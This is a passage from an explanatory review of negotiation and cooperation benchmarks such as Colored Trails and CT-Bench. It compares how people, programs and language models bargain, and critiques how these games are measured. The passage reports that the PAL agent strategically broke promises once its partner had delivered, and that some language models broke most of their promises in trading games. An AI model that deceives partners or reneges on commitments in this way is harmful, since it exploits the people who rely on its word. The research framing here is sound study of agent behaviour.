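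Cooperative programs risk being exploited. To test this, the researchers had one student program play with three highly cooperative ones. On the board where all players needed help, the cooperative programs averaged 193 points and the student program 151. On the other board, the student program scored 198 and the cooperative programs 169. Even there, the cooperative programs scored more than twice as much as four copies of a student program did when playing together.

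### Why equilibrium play fails with people

Researchers then tried to build agents that could negotiate with people. An obvious starting point was to compute an equilibrium and have the agent play it. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) reviewed more than a decade of this work and found that such agents mostly did badly. In one Colored Trails game, the equilibrium agent made very selfish offers in the last round, because a rational partner should accept any gain. People rejected most of these offers, and the agent ended up with less than people who played the same role.

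Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, replaced the rational partner with one whose behaviour the agent learned from data. In their model, a person who receives an offer weighs four things:

- their own gain over having no deal
- the two players' combined gain
- how far ahead of the proposer they would finish
- how much more they would gain than the proposer

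The last two can point in opposite directions. On the asymmetric CT-Bench board used earlier, a price of two blue chips for one red leaves P-Blue 10 points behind P-Red, but P-Blue has gained 60 points more. The model multiplies each item by a weight and adds the results to get a total, *u*. Then:

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*))

The chance is 50% when *u* is 0 and about 88% when *u* is 2, which allows for human mistakes. The agent chooses the offer with the highest expected score, including what it would get if the person refused. It also accounts for several types of people with different weights, since a competitive player may reject an offer that a generous one would accept. Gal and colleagues report that agents like this did better than agents playing the equilibrium.

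### An agent that breaks the promise that matters

The problem is harder when players can also break their agreements. In *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, Haim, Gal and colleagues (2012) built an agent called PAL for a two-player version of Colored Trails in which agreements are not binding. In each round, the players negotiate, then secretly and simultaneously choose which chips to send, and then move one step. On some boards both players need each other's chips, and on others only one player needs the other's.

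PAL learned from 398 earlier games that people had played against one another or simpler programs. It estimates how likely a person is to accept an offer and how many of the promised chips they will send, and it plans two rounds ahead. After training, it played one game against each of 157 students in Lebanon, the United States and Israel, who had been led to expect human opponents. In the table, reliability measures how fully a player delivered what it had promised, with 1 meaning full delivery.

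| Country | PAL's score | People's score | PAL's reliability | People's reliability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lebanon | 132.6 | 94.9 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| United States | 192.6 | 75.8 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Israel | 152.8 | 97.9 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

PAL outscored people everywhere, though it kept its promises less often than they did. Kraus notes that an agent that always cheated, as the equilibrium requires, usually failed to reach its goal. PAL tended to keep its promises while it still needed its partner. In one game in Lebanon, it honoured a swap of two chips for two. The next agreement would give PAL everything it needed to finish. The person sent all the promised chips, and PAL sent nothing.

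An earlier agent, which was honest and followed hand-written rules, did worse. Gal, Kraus and colleagues (2011) tested it in *An adaptive agent for negotiating with people in different cultures*, and people in Lebanon outscored it because it was so reliable that they could take advantage of it.

PAL succeeded, but its combined scores with its partners were low. On boards where both players needed help, a pair could score 360 points if both finished by a shortest route. PAL and its partners averaged a combined 180 in Lebanon, 201 in Israel and 235 in the United States. Haim and colleagues don't give scores for two people playing each other on these boards, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall PAL caused.

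The differences between countries also need careful interpretation. Among Americans who could finish alone, reliability was 0.1 in the earlier games but 0.69 against PAL, so the partner's behaviour probably matters at least as much as nationality.

### When people miss a goal they can already reach

Equilibrium play worked in only one of the Colored Trails games that Kraus reviewed, the three-player contract game. Haim, Gal and colleagues (2017) tested it with 500 students in Israel, the United States and China in *Human–computer negotiation in a three player market setting*. One player is a customer who moves across the board, and the other two are rival service providers, each at a goal square. When the customer reaches a provider, both get 150 points. Every leftover chip is worth 5 points. Accepted trades take effect automatically.

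The customer starts with enough chips to reach either goal, so the providers have to compete for its business. In equilibrium, a provider offers all 40 of its chips for 11 of the customer's. The provider then holds 55 points in chips and collects 150 when the customer arrives, for a total of 205. If the customer goes to the rival instead, the provider keeps its 40 chips and scores 200.

An agent using the equilibrium strategy as the customer averaged 403 points in Israel, 383 in the United States and 365 in China. People in the same role, playing against other people, averaged 294, 279 and 231. The agent asked for far more than people did and usually got it, perhaps because each provider feared losing the customer to the other.

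People also lost points by failing to reach a goal even though they had the chips for it from the start. In games among people, this happened to 17% of customers in Israel, 7% in the United States and 40% in China. Some traded away chips they needed. Others became so absorbed in negotiating that they didn't move, which ended the game. The researchers paid players $12 whatever their score, which may have made some careless, though earlier work with the game had found little difference between fixed pay and pay by results.

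These failures made the equilibrium strategy a poor one for the provider. Its offer of 40 chips for 11 gains 5 points if the customer arrives and loses 145 if the customer reaches no goal, so the provider must be about 97% sure of an arrival before the offer is better than keeping its chips. A revised agent that allowed for human error and avoided risk offered 33 chips in the United States, 26 in Israel and 19 in China. It averaged 240 points in Israel and 255 in China, compared with 200 and 220 for people.

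People in these games helped more than theory predicts, but they also made obvious mistakes, so a human baseline is not a standard of good play.

### Trading chips with private values

Qian and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of people and language models. Their game keeps the coloured chips but has no board. Three players start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players take turns proposing a swap, three times each, and the other two accept or decline without discussion. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random to make the trade.

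Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States, who played 144 games with two, three or four colours. Each person played two games and received what they had gained in one of them as a bonus. The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with groups of copies of one language model and with groups of specially written programs.

To judge the results, they calculated the best surplus each group could have reached if everyone's values were known. This is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which both the goal and the limits are simple sums. If *v* is what a player thinks a chip is worth and *a* is how many of that colour the player ends up with, the aim is to:

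maximise the sum of *v* × *a* over all players and colours

The total number of chips of each colour must stay the same, nobody can hold fewer than zero, and nobody may end up worse off than they started. An invented game with two colours shows how it works:

| Player | Value of a blue chip | Value at the start | Best final holding | Value at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Ann | $0.90 | $14 | 30 blue | $27 |
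| Ben | $0.30 | $8 | 16 green | $8 |
| Cal | $0.20 | $7 | 14 green | $7 |
| **Total** | | **$29** | | **$42** |

The best possible surplus is $13, so a group that gained $8 would score 62%. But Ann gets the whole $13 in this solution, so Ben and Cal would have no reason to agree to it. The calculation sets an upper limit on the total and doesn't predict a fair or likely deal. The limit is even harder to reach when values are private, because players can gain by hiding what a chip is worth to them.

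| Share of best surplus | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian program | 74% | 80% | 73% |

GPT-4o scored about as well as people, and the small gap between them in the three-colour game could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). Both language models date from May 2024, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

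The Bayesian program keeps a list of values the other players might hold and strikes out those that don't fit what they accept or reject. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself. It did best of all, but it was built for this one game.

### Equal totals, different bargaining

People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. The next table describes the proposals that other players accepted in the three-colour game.

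| Proposer | Average gain for proposer | Chips offered per chip requested |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Bayesian program | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o gave away many chips in return for few and kept little of the benefit. This didn't hurt the group's total, because what a proposer gives up goes to whoever accepts. The harm came later, because GPT-4o often committed its chips early and then couldn't take a better offer. Qian and colleagues describe a player who swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn, another player offered ten for ten, worth $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left.

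People more often passed up a better move, for example by turning down a small profit. They also liked to trade chips one for one, even though chips could differ tenfold in value. About half of the Prog-Trading contracts on CT-Bench's asymmetric boards were balanced in the same way, so people, too, judge deals by counting what changes hands. This habit doesn't seem to reflect much thought about the other side's gain. After the game, some people said they had aimed for profit and others for cooperation, and neither strategy was associated with higher earnings.

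The difference in style matters once people and models play together. Generous agents lose nothing as a group when they play only each other, but one playing against the Bayesian program, or against people who bargain as hard as those in Cooperate to Compete, might end up with very little. Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their totals don't show whether this would happen.

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 players access to an agent that could advise them, comment on their plans or trade for them. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Qian and colleagues had dropped from their main comparison because it couldn't reliably propose valid trades. With better prompts and supporting software, groups of these agents outperformed groups of people. A score in this game therefore depends on the model's set-up as well as the model.

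Groups gained significantly more only when people could hand over their turns completely to an agent. Yet 44% of people preferred the adviser and 19% preferred the agent. The agent's proposals created more total surplus than people's own, but people who received them as advice often changed or ignored them. Players trading for themselves also did 21.6% better when others let the agent play, so in this case the agent didn't succeed by making its partners worse off.

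Language models might one day supply a human baseline by imitating people. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this with the 144 games that Qian and colleagues had recorded and two other kinds of game. A model came closer to the spread of human results when its prompt included a trait measured in real players, and one well-chosen trait worked about as well as a full profile. But when profiles from one kind of game were used for another, the predictions were sometimes worse than those made without a profile. For a new game such as CT-Bench, researchers would still need to recruit people.

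## How far do these games measure the ability to cooperate?

A pair of agents can do badly in CT-Bench because they misread the board, bargain poorly, or don't try to help each other. They can also do well for reasons mostly unrelated to skill. Some of the benchmark's design choices reduce this ambiguity, and others add to it.

### Unwilling or just obedient?

CT-Bench gives every player the same instructions to act selfishly. Wyse and colleagues wrote them partly to discourage "overly pro-social behavior", but they did not test neutral instructions, so some of the low cooperation could be due to players following these instructions.

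Selfishness doesn't explain failed deals on mutually dependent boards, where a selfish player needs a deal as much as a generous one does. It is a better explanation on asymmetric boards in Pay-for-Partner mode, where a selfish P-Red has good reason to expect a broken promise and refuse. No pair of players both profited there without a contract, but that is weak evidence of incompetence. Both players profited on only 20% of asymmetric boards even with ordinary swaps, which remove the risk of a broken promise.

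The wording of the other prompts may explain part of that. The prompt for proposing a swap tells players to check whether they need a trade and to offer only spare chips. P-Red never needs to trade on an asymmetric board, so a model that takes this literally won't propose a profitable swap. The prompt for answering an offer asks whether the trade "helps you reach your goal", and a profitable swap doesn't do that for a player who can already get there. P-Red may therefore turn down a good offer because it is answering that question and not considering its score. However, the system prompt explains that leftover chips are worth points, and some models did find profitable swaps. Rerunning the boards with a prompt that asks about the final score would show how much the wording matters.

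The same instruction also affects some models much more than others. In *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues had six copies of a model negotiate over a building project, first with cooperative prompts and then with greedy ones. Greedy prompts cut the share of successful deals from 85% to 15% for Qwen2.5-72B, but only from 55% to 50% for GPT-4o mini. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude kept its prosocial tendencies even under a selfish prompt. When all models receive selfish instructions, their ranking therefore depends partly on how closely each one follows those instructions.

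### Generous, or just keen to trade?

Some models have the opposite problem and help even when their instructions rule it out, which obedience can't explain. LLaMA Maverick, the top scorer, and LLaMA Scout made by far the most "bad trades", which gained nothing for a player who could finish alone. Wyse and colleagues see this as a sign that the two models are too prosocial.

The evidence for that is mixed, because the measure counts bad trades without dividing by the total number of trades. In ordinary trading without contracts, Maverick averaged 4.7 trades per game and Scout 4.0, while the other four models averaged between 1.4 and 2.1. A model that trades three times as often will probably make more bad trades even if it judges each one equally well. On asymmetric boards, two copies of Maverick also both made a profit more often than two copies of any other model.

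Some bad trades can't be acts of generosity. On an independent board, for example, swapping one red chip for one blue chip changes neither player's score, and neither player needs the chip it receives. A model that makes this trade has probably either misunderstood the situation or treated trading as the goal of the game. Counting bad trades as a share of all trades, separately for each type of board, would help to distinguish generosity from confusion.

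The more serious problem is that joint reward depends on both a model's ability and its tendencies. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, using benchmarks to measure how well a model does a task and "litmus tests" to measure differences in character, where a higher score isn't necessarily better. By this distinction, joint reward is closer to a benchmark on mutually dependent boards, since both players need the deal. On asymmetric boards it is closer to a litmus test, because P-Red can raise the total by giving its chips away.

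### Do players understand their own position?

The prompt supplies the best routes, so few failures should come from trouble finding a path. But a player can know its route and still not understand what it implies.

The published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, described earlier, shows how. P-Blue needed two red chips for its route and had none, but it wrote that it could reach the goal by a longer path that avoided red squares. No such path exists on a mutually dependent board. P-Red's prompt included P-Blue's route and chip needs, yet P-Red replied that P-Blue's summary was correct.

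The prompt may have contributed to this mistake. It labels the route "Best path to goal" and lists the chips required, but doesn't show whether the player can finish alone. A player who can't complete the "best" path without help might reasonably assume that a slower one is possible. The benchmark's software has already calculated that every path needs the partner's chips, so the prompt could easily include that fact.

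One transcript can't show how common such errors are, but they matter because they can be mistaken for bargaining styles. A player who wrongly thinks it can finish alone will make tough demands, and one who wrongly thinks it needs help will make generous offers. The Haiku player described earlier, who threatened to strand a partner on an independent board, seemed aggressive but had probably just misread its partner's position.

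The models do well on the independent boards, which are meant to catch misunderstandings. A player on these boards only has to follow a route in its own colour, so success shows that it knows how to move and pay. It doesn't show that the player can recognise when it or its partner is stuck.

### What happens with a different partner?

In self-play, both players share the same habits. Two copies of a model that always proposes an even swap will agree quickly, even if the model would have trouble with a partner who wanted something else. Wyse and colleagues tested this by pairing GPT-4.1 with Haiku 4.5 and with Qwen-3-30B. Each pair played the 20 mutually dependent boards in Pay-for-Partner mode, in both orders, without a contract and with each of the three contract types, for a total of 320 games across the two pairs.

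The table shows the average scores without a contract and with Prog-Trading, in which software carries out a list of agreed squares. The last column shows the share of promises each player kept without a contract.

| P-Red and P-Blue | Scores, no contract | Scores, Prog-Trading | Promises kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 | 60.9 each | 63.5 each | – |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 | 78% and 100% |
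| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 | 100% and 70% |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 | 27% and 0% |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 | 6% and 79% |

GPT-4.1 averaged 60.9 points against itself but almost nothing against Qwen-3-30B without a contract. Each average covers only 20 games, but a gap of nearly 60 points is too large to be chance. GPT-4.1's self-play score therefore measures how well it does with a partner that mostly keeps its word, and is a poor predictor of its score with one that doesn't.

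The order of play changed how the deal failed. As P-Red, Qwen-3-30B let GPT-4.1 pay for its moves, finished, and then stopped cooperating. As P-Blue, according to Wyse and colleagues, it rejected GPT-4.1's offers. That can't be the full explanation, because they also found that Qwen-3-30B made 31 promises as P-Blue and broke all of them.

Promise-keeping also depended on the partner. GPT-4.1 kept between 70% and 79% of its promises in three of the four pairings, but only 6 of 22 when it played P-Red against Qwen-3-30B. It may have been retaliating, or it may no longer have had a reason to help. Either way, testing a model with one set of partners does not show how often it would defect with others.

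Prog-Trading largely solved the problem with Qwen-3-30B, raising GPT-4.1's average to 54.0 as P-Red and 48.5 as P-Blue. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the stronger model helps the weaker one but does worse itself. This fits Qwen-3-30B's score of 65.2 as P-Red, compared with 50.0 against itself. As P-Blue, however, it scored 47.2, slightly less than in self-play, so the benefit to the weaker model depended on its role.

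With the contract, the combined score of GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 fell from above 130 points to about 120. Without it, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises, while GPT-4.1 broke about a quarter of its own. GPT-4.1 finished 7 to 9 points ahead, so it clearly benefited from having an honest partner.

These games support the main claim about enforcement better than self-play could, but they cover only three models, and every pair includes GPT-4.1. None of the games use asymmetric boards, where an unfamiliar partner might bargain hardest.

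### A contest built around unfamiliar partners

The Concordia Contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, focused on cooperation with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, in which 25 teams built agents around the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2. The agents had to cooperate in five kinds of text-based situation, such as haggling over fruit, organising a strike, or choosing a pub with friends.

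Teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked the agents on 14 new ones. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent played with a few outsiders, which showed whether a cooperative group could withstand an uncooperative newcomer. In "visitor" scenarios, the tested agent was in the minority, which showed whether a newcomer could adapt to the habits of others. CT-Bench's self-play has no outsiders.

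The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a standard "rational" agent. Agents had particular trouble in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or following conventions, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024 and sometimes produced meaningless output, so the scores are weak evidence about current models. The more useful finding is that several participants reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the new ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the examples. CT-Bench's boards and code are public, so developers could tune their agents to them too. But the test uses only 80 of the 3,432 possible boards, so researchers could easily draw new ones.

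The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models maintained their performance with new partners in Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which all players have the same goal, while agents trained by reinforcement learning did much worse. The results probably differ from those in CT-Bench because no player in Overcooked-AI gains by breaking a promise. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game that depends on inferring what others know, most language-model agents barely scored.

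### How much could luck have changed the results?

Most models played each board only once per setting, and their replies are partly random, so a second run could end differently. Wyse and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing GPT-4.1's original run with its five runs per board, which covered 1,600 games.

The contract types ranked in the same order in the single run and the five runs. The share of games in which both players finished changed by about three percentage points or less with Prog-Trading and Prog-Points, by four points without a contract, and by ten with NL-Trading, in which the conversation itself is the contract.

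A ten-point change is as large as the gap between most of the models under NL-Trading. In Pay-for-Partner mode, five of the six finished together in 55% to 65% of games, so a single run isn't enough to rank those five, though it is enough to show that Qwen-3-30B did worse, at 29%.

Results for a single type of board are less certain still. Each model plays only 20 mutually dependent boards, so if its true success rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. Averages over six models vary less. The check also covers only one model, and its five runs used the same prompt, so it measures variation between runs but not the effect of changing the prompt.

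### What happened when others repeated a similar test?

No outside team appears to have repeated CT-Bench yet, but two teams have repeated a negotiation benchmark that Abdelnabi and colleagues published in 2024. The older benchmark uses "scorable games", exercises from negotiation courses in which each party has a private list of what each option is worth to it.

In the main game, six parties negotiate over a sports complex. They must settle five issues, such as where to build and how much to compensate other cities, with 720 possible deals. One party, the developer, makes the final proposal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum score, including the developer and one other party with a veto.

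*Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the negotiation was necessary by having the developer propose a deal alone, using only the public description of the game. With one attempt, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 90% of these runs, compared with 80% when six agents talked for many rounds. With ten runs per setting, the two results are about equal.

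The developer could do this because the description revealed so much about what the other parties wanted. It could guess without any conversation, for example, that a party called the Environmental League would oppose permanent ecological damage. The other five parties didn't really vote, since software accepted any deal that met their minimums. García and colleagues conclude that the game mainly tests whether a model can infer a compromise and format its answer correctly.

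CT-Bench passes this test on mutually dependent boards, where players who never interact score 0. It is less clear that the game requires much bargaining skill. With ordinary swaps, a short program could find a six-move route, ask for the chips it lacks, and offer the same number in return, or one more if the partner can finish alone. Two copies of this program would reach the maximum of 140 points, so a model that scores lower has missed something fairly simple. Both copies would also profit on asymmetric boards.

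Carrasco Pollo and colleagues studied whether the older benchmark could rank models. The table shows how often three models reached a successful deal in 20 attempts at each version of the game.

| Game | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base game | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Base game, reworded | 55% | 60% | 95% |
| Game 1 | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| Game 2 | 15% | 40% | 30% |
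| Game 3 | 55% | 0% | 80% |

Mistral-Small nearly matched the best model in the base game but never succeeded in game 3, even though the games were similar in structure and all involved a construction project. Models would therefore rank differently depending on which game a researcher chose.

Results also depended on the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested prompts with all 16 combinations of four reasoning steps, such as estimating the other parties' preferences or planning ahead. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. The researchers also found errors in the original scoring software. For example, if the developer's last proposal was unreadable, the software used an earlier one, which inflated the results.

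GPT-4o mini succeeded in 55% of base games in one reproduction and 80% in the other. Both teams had to reconstruct some of the prompts and ran few games, and either could explain the gap.

Some of the original findings held up. Larger models usually did better, and making every party greedy reduced the number of deals, though hardly at all for GPT-4o mini. Broad effects with an obvious cause replicated better than the ranking of models or the claim about which skill the game measured. If CT-Bench follows the same pattern, the finding that enforcing promises helps when a partner is unreliable will probably hold up, but Maverick's first place is less likely to.

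### Can one small game stand for cooperation in general?

CT-Bench pairs two players for a single game with one goal, so they can't build a reputation, form a coalition, or look for a better partner. It has no human players for comparison, and the six models tested are well behind today's best. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and defend the simple design because it allows controlled comparisons. They also chose a mix of large and small models to limit the cost of running many long games.

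Keeping the game small is reasonable, since a larger one would make it harder to tell why a deal failed, but that doesn't justify treating the score as a general measure of cooperation. The game is also an easy test of the contracts, because players see the whole board before they negotiate and nothing unexpected happens afterwards. Wyse and colleagues suspect that such precise contracts would work less well where players can't foresee every outcome.

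Behaviour may not carry over even to a game with identical incentives. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many descriptions of each of seven simple economic games, changing the story and style but not the payoffs. They fitted a statistical model that predicted a language model's choices from the payoffs in some of the descriptions, then tested it on a description left out of the fitting. They compared its predictions with those of a statistical model fitted directly to that description.

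The two would predict equally well if a language model responded only to the payoffs, but often they didn't, so the findings about the model's behaviour held only for certain wordings. Asking models to reason step by step helped on average but not in every case. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason, was more consistent than the others. Most of the tested models were small, so newer reasoning models may do better.

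CT-Bench always uses the same coloured squares and chips, so its results may depend on how the game is described. In ContractSim, breach rates changed when researchers retold the catering game as a story about hotels. Researchers could test CT-Bench for the same effect by keeping the payoffs and changing the story to one about machine parts or delivery permits.

### Do game scores predict behaviour in real work?

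No published study appears to have tested whether a model's results in CT-Bench or Colored Trails predict how it behaves as an agent at work. The closest evidence is in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), which tested 41 open-weight models in six economic games about effort, shared resources and contributions to a group. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports, with a shared budget for computing costs.

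The games predicted some of the results, even after the researchers accounted for model size and scores on three standard benchmarks. The clearest pattern came from a game in which players draw on a common pool to improve their own work, and one weak contribution can ruin the result for everyone. Models that took more from the pool produced worse reports on all three measures. An increase of one standard deviation in the amount taken was associated with a drop of about 2 points in accuracy, 16 in quality and 23 in completeness, each on a scale of 0 to 100.

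Models that cooperated more in the other games were not consistently better teammates. Models that put in more effort in a coordination game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Those that contributed more to their group in a public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports.

Two of the estimates are hard to believe. Taking more from a shared resource was associated with a 65-point rise in report quality, while taking more in a nearly identical game with punishments was associated with a 52-point fall. Large, opposite estimates like these often arise when two measures are too similar for a statistical model to separate their effects. The study covers 17,388 team runs but only 41 models, and its main formula has no term for other differences between models, so the published uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow.

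Kumar and colleagues describe their results as associations, not causal effects, and the work itself used synthetic data. Their study is encouraging evidence that simple games can provide useful information about teamwork, but it doesn't validate a bargaining game, because none of their six games involves haggling over a trade.

Agents can also fail to work together even when their interests don't conflict. In *CooperBench* (2026), two coding agents each add a feature to the same software, and their changes can clash. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks, about 50% lower than the rate for one agent adding both features. A good score in a chip-trading game wouldn't show whether an agent can avoid overwriting another agent's code.

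*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) presents results from a much larger set of games, 38 in all, but it also leaves open whether the tendencies they reveal carry over to conversations with real money at stake. A direct test would give the same models CT-Bench and a realistic procurement task with similar incentives, then check whether the models that kept promises or found good deals in CT-Bench also did so in the procurement task.

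### Separating willingness, understanding and skill

Researchers could answer many of these doubts with small changes to CT-Bench. The easiest is to ask each player before the negotiation whether it can reach the goal alone, whether its partner can, and what a spare chip is worth to it at the end. One benchmark that *Agentic Large Language Models* describes already combines play with questions about the game. If a player answers wrongly, its later behaviour is poor evidence about its willingness to cooperate. A second version of the prompt could state the correct answers. If scores rose sharply, that would show misunderstanding was a major cause of the failures.

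A program could test an agent's willingness to cooperate by making the offers. Suppose the program plays P-Blue, needs one red chip and offers two blue chips for it. P-Red gains 5 points by accepting. If P-Red answered the questions correctly and still refuses, neither poor planning nor a failure to think of the deal can explain the refusal. Running the same offer with selfish, neutral and cooperative instructions would show how much of the refusal comes from the prompt. A one-for-one offer would then test generosity, since P-Red would neither gain nor lose points by accepting.

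Software could also play the other side and accept any profitable offer, leaving the model to find one. Yadav and colleagues found that this kind of division revealed different weaknesses in different models. In their information-sharing task, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% of the best possible output when software made the requests, but only 26% when it had to make them itself. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. Clear step-by-step instructions helped models that struggled with the task, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that withheld information.

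To measure bargaining skill, researchers need partners whose limits they know. *TERMS Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) uses such partners in its negotiation test so that researchers can trace a failure to the model under test. In CT-Bench, P-Blue could be programmed to pay up to six blue chips for one red. A P-Red that settles for two would then score 20 points less than it could have. Each model should play both roles against the same set of partners, with each side opening half of the negotiations, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a strong position or the first offer for skill.
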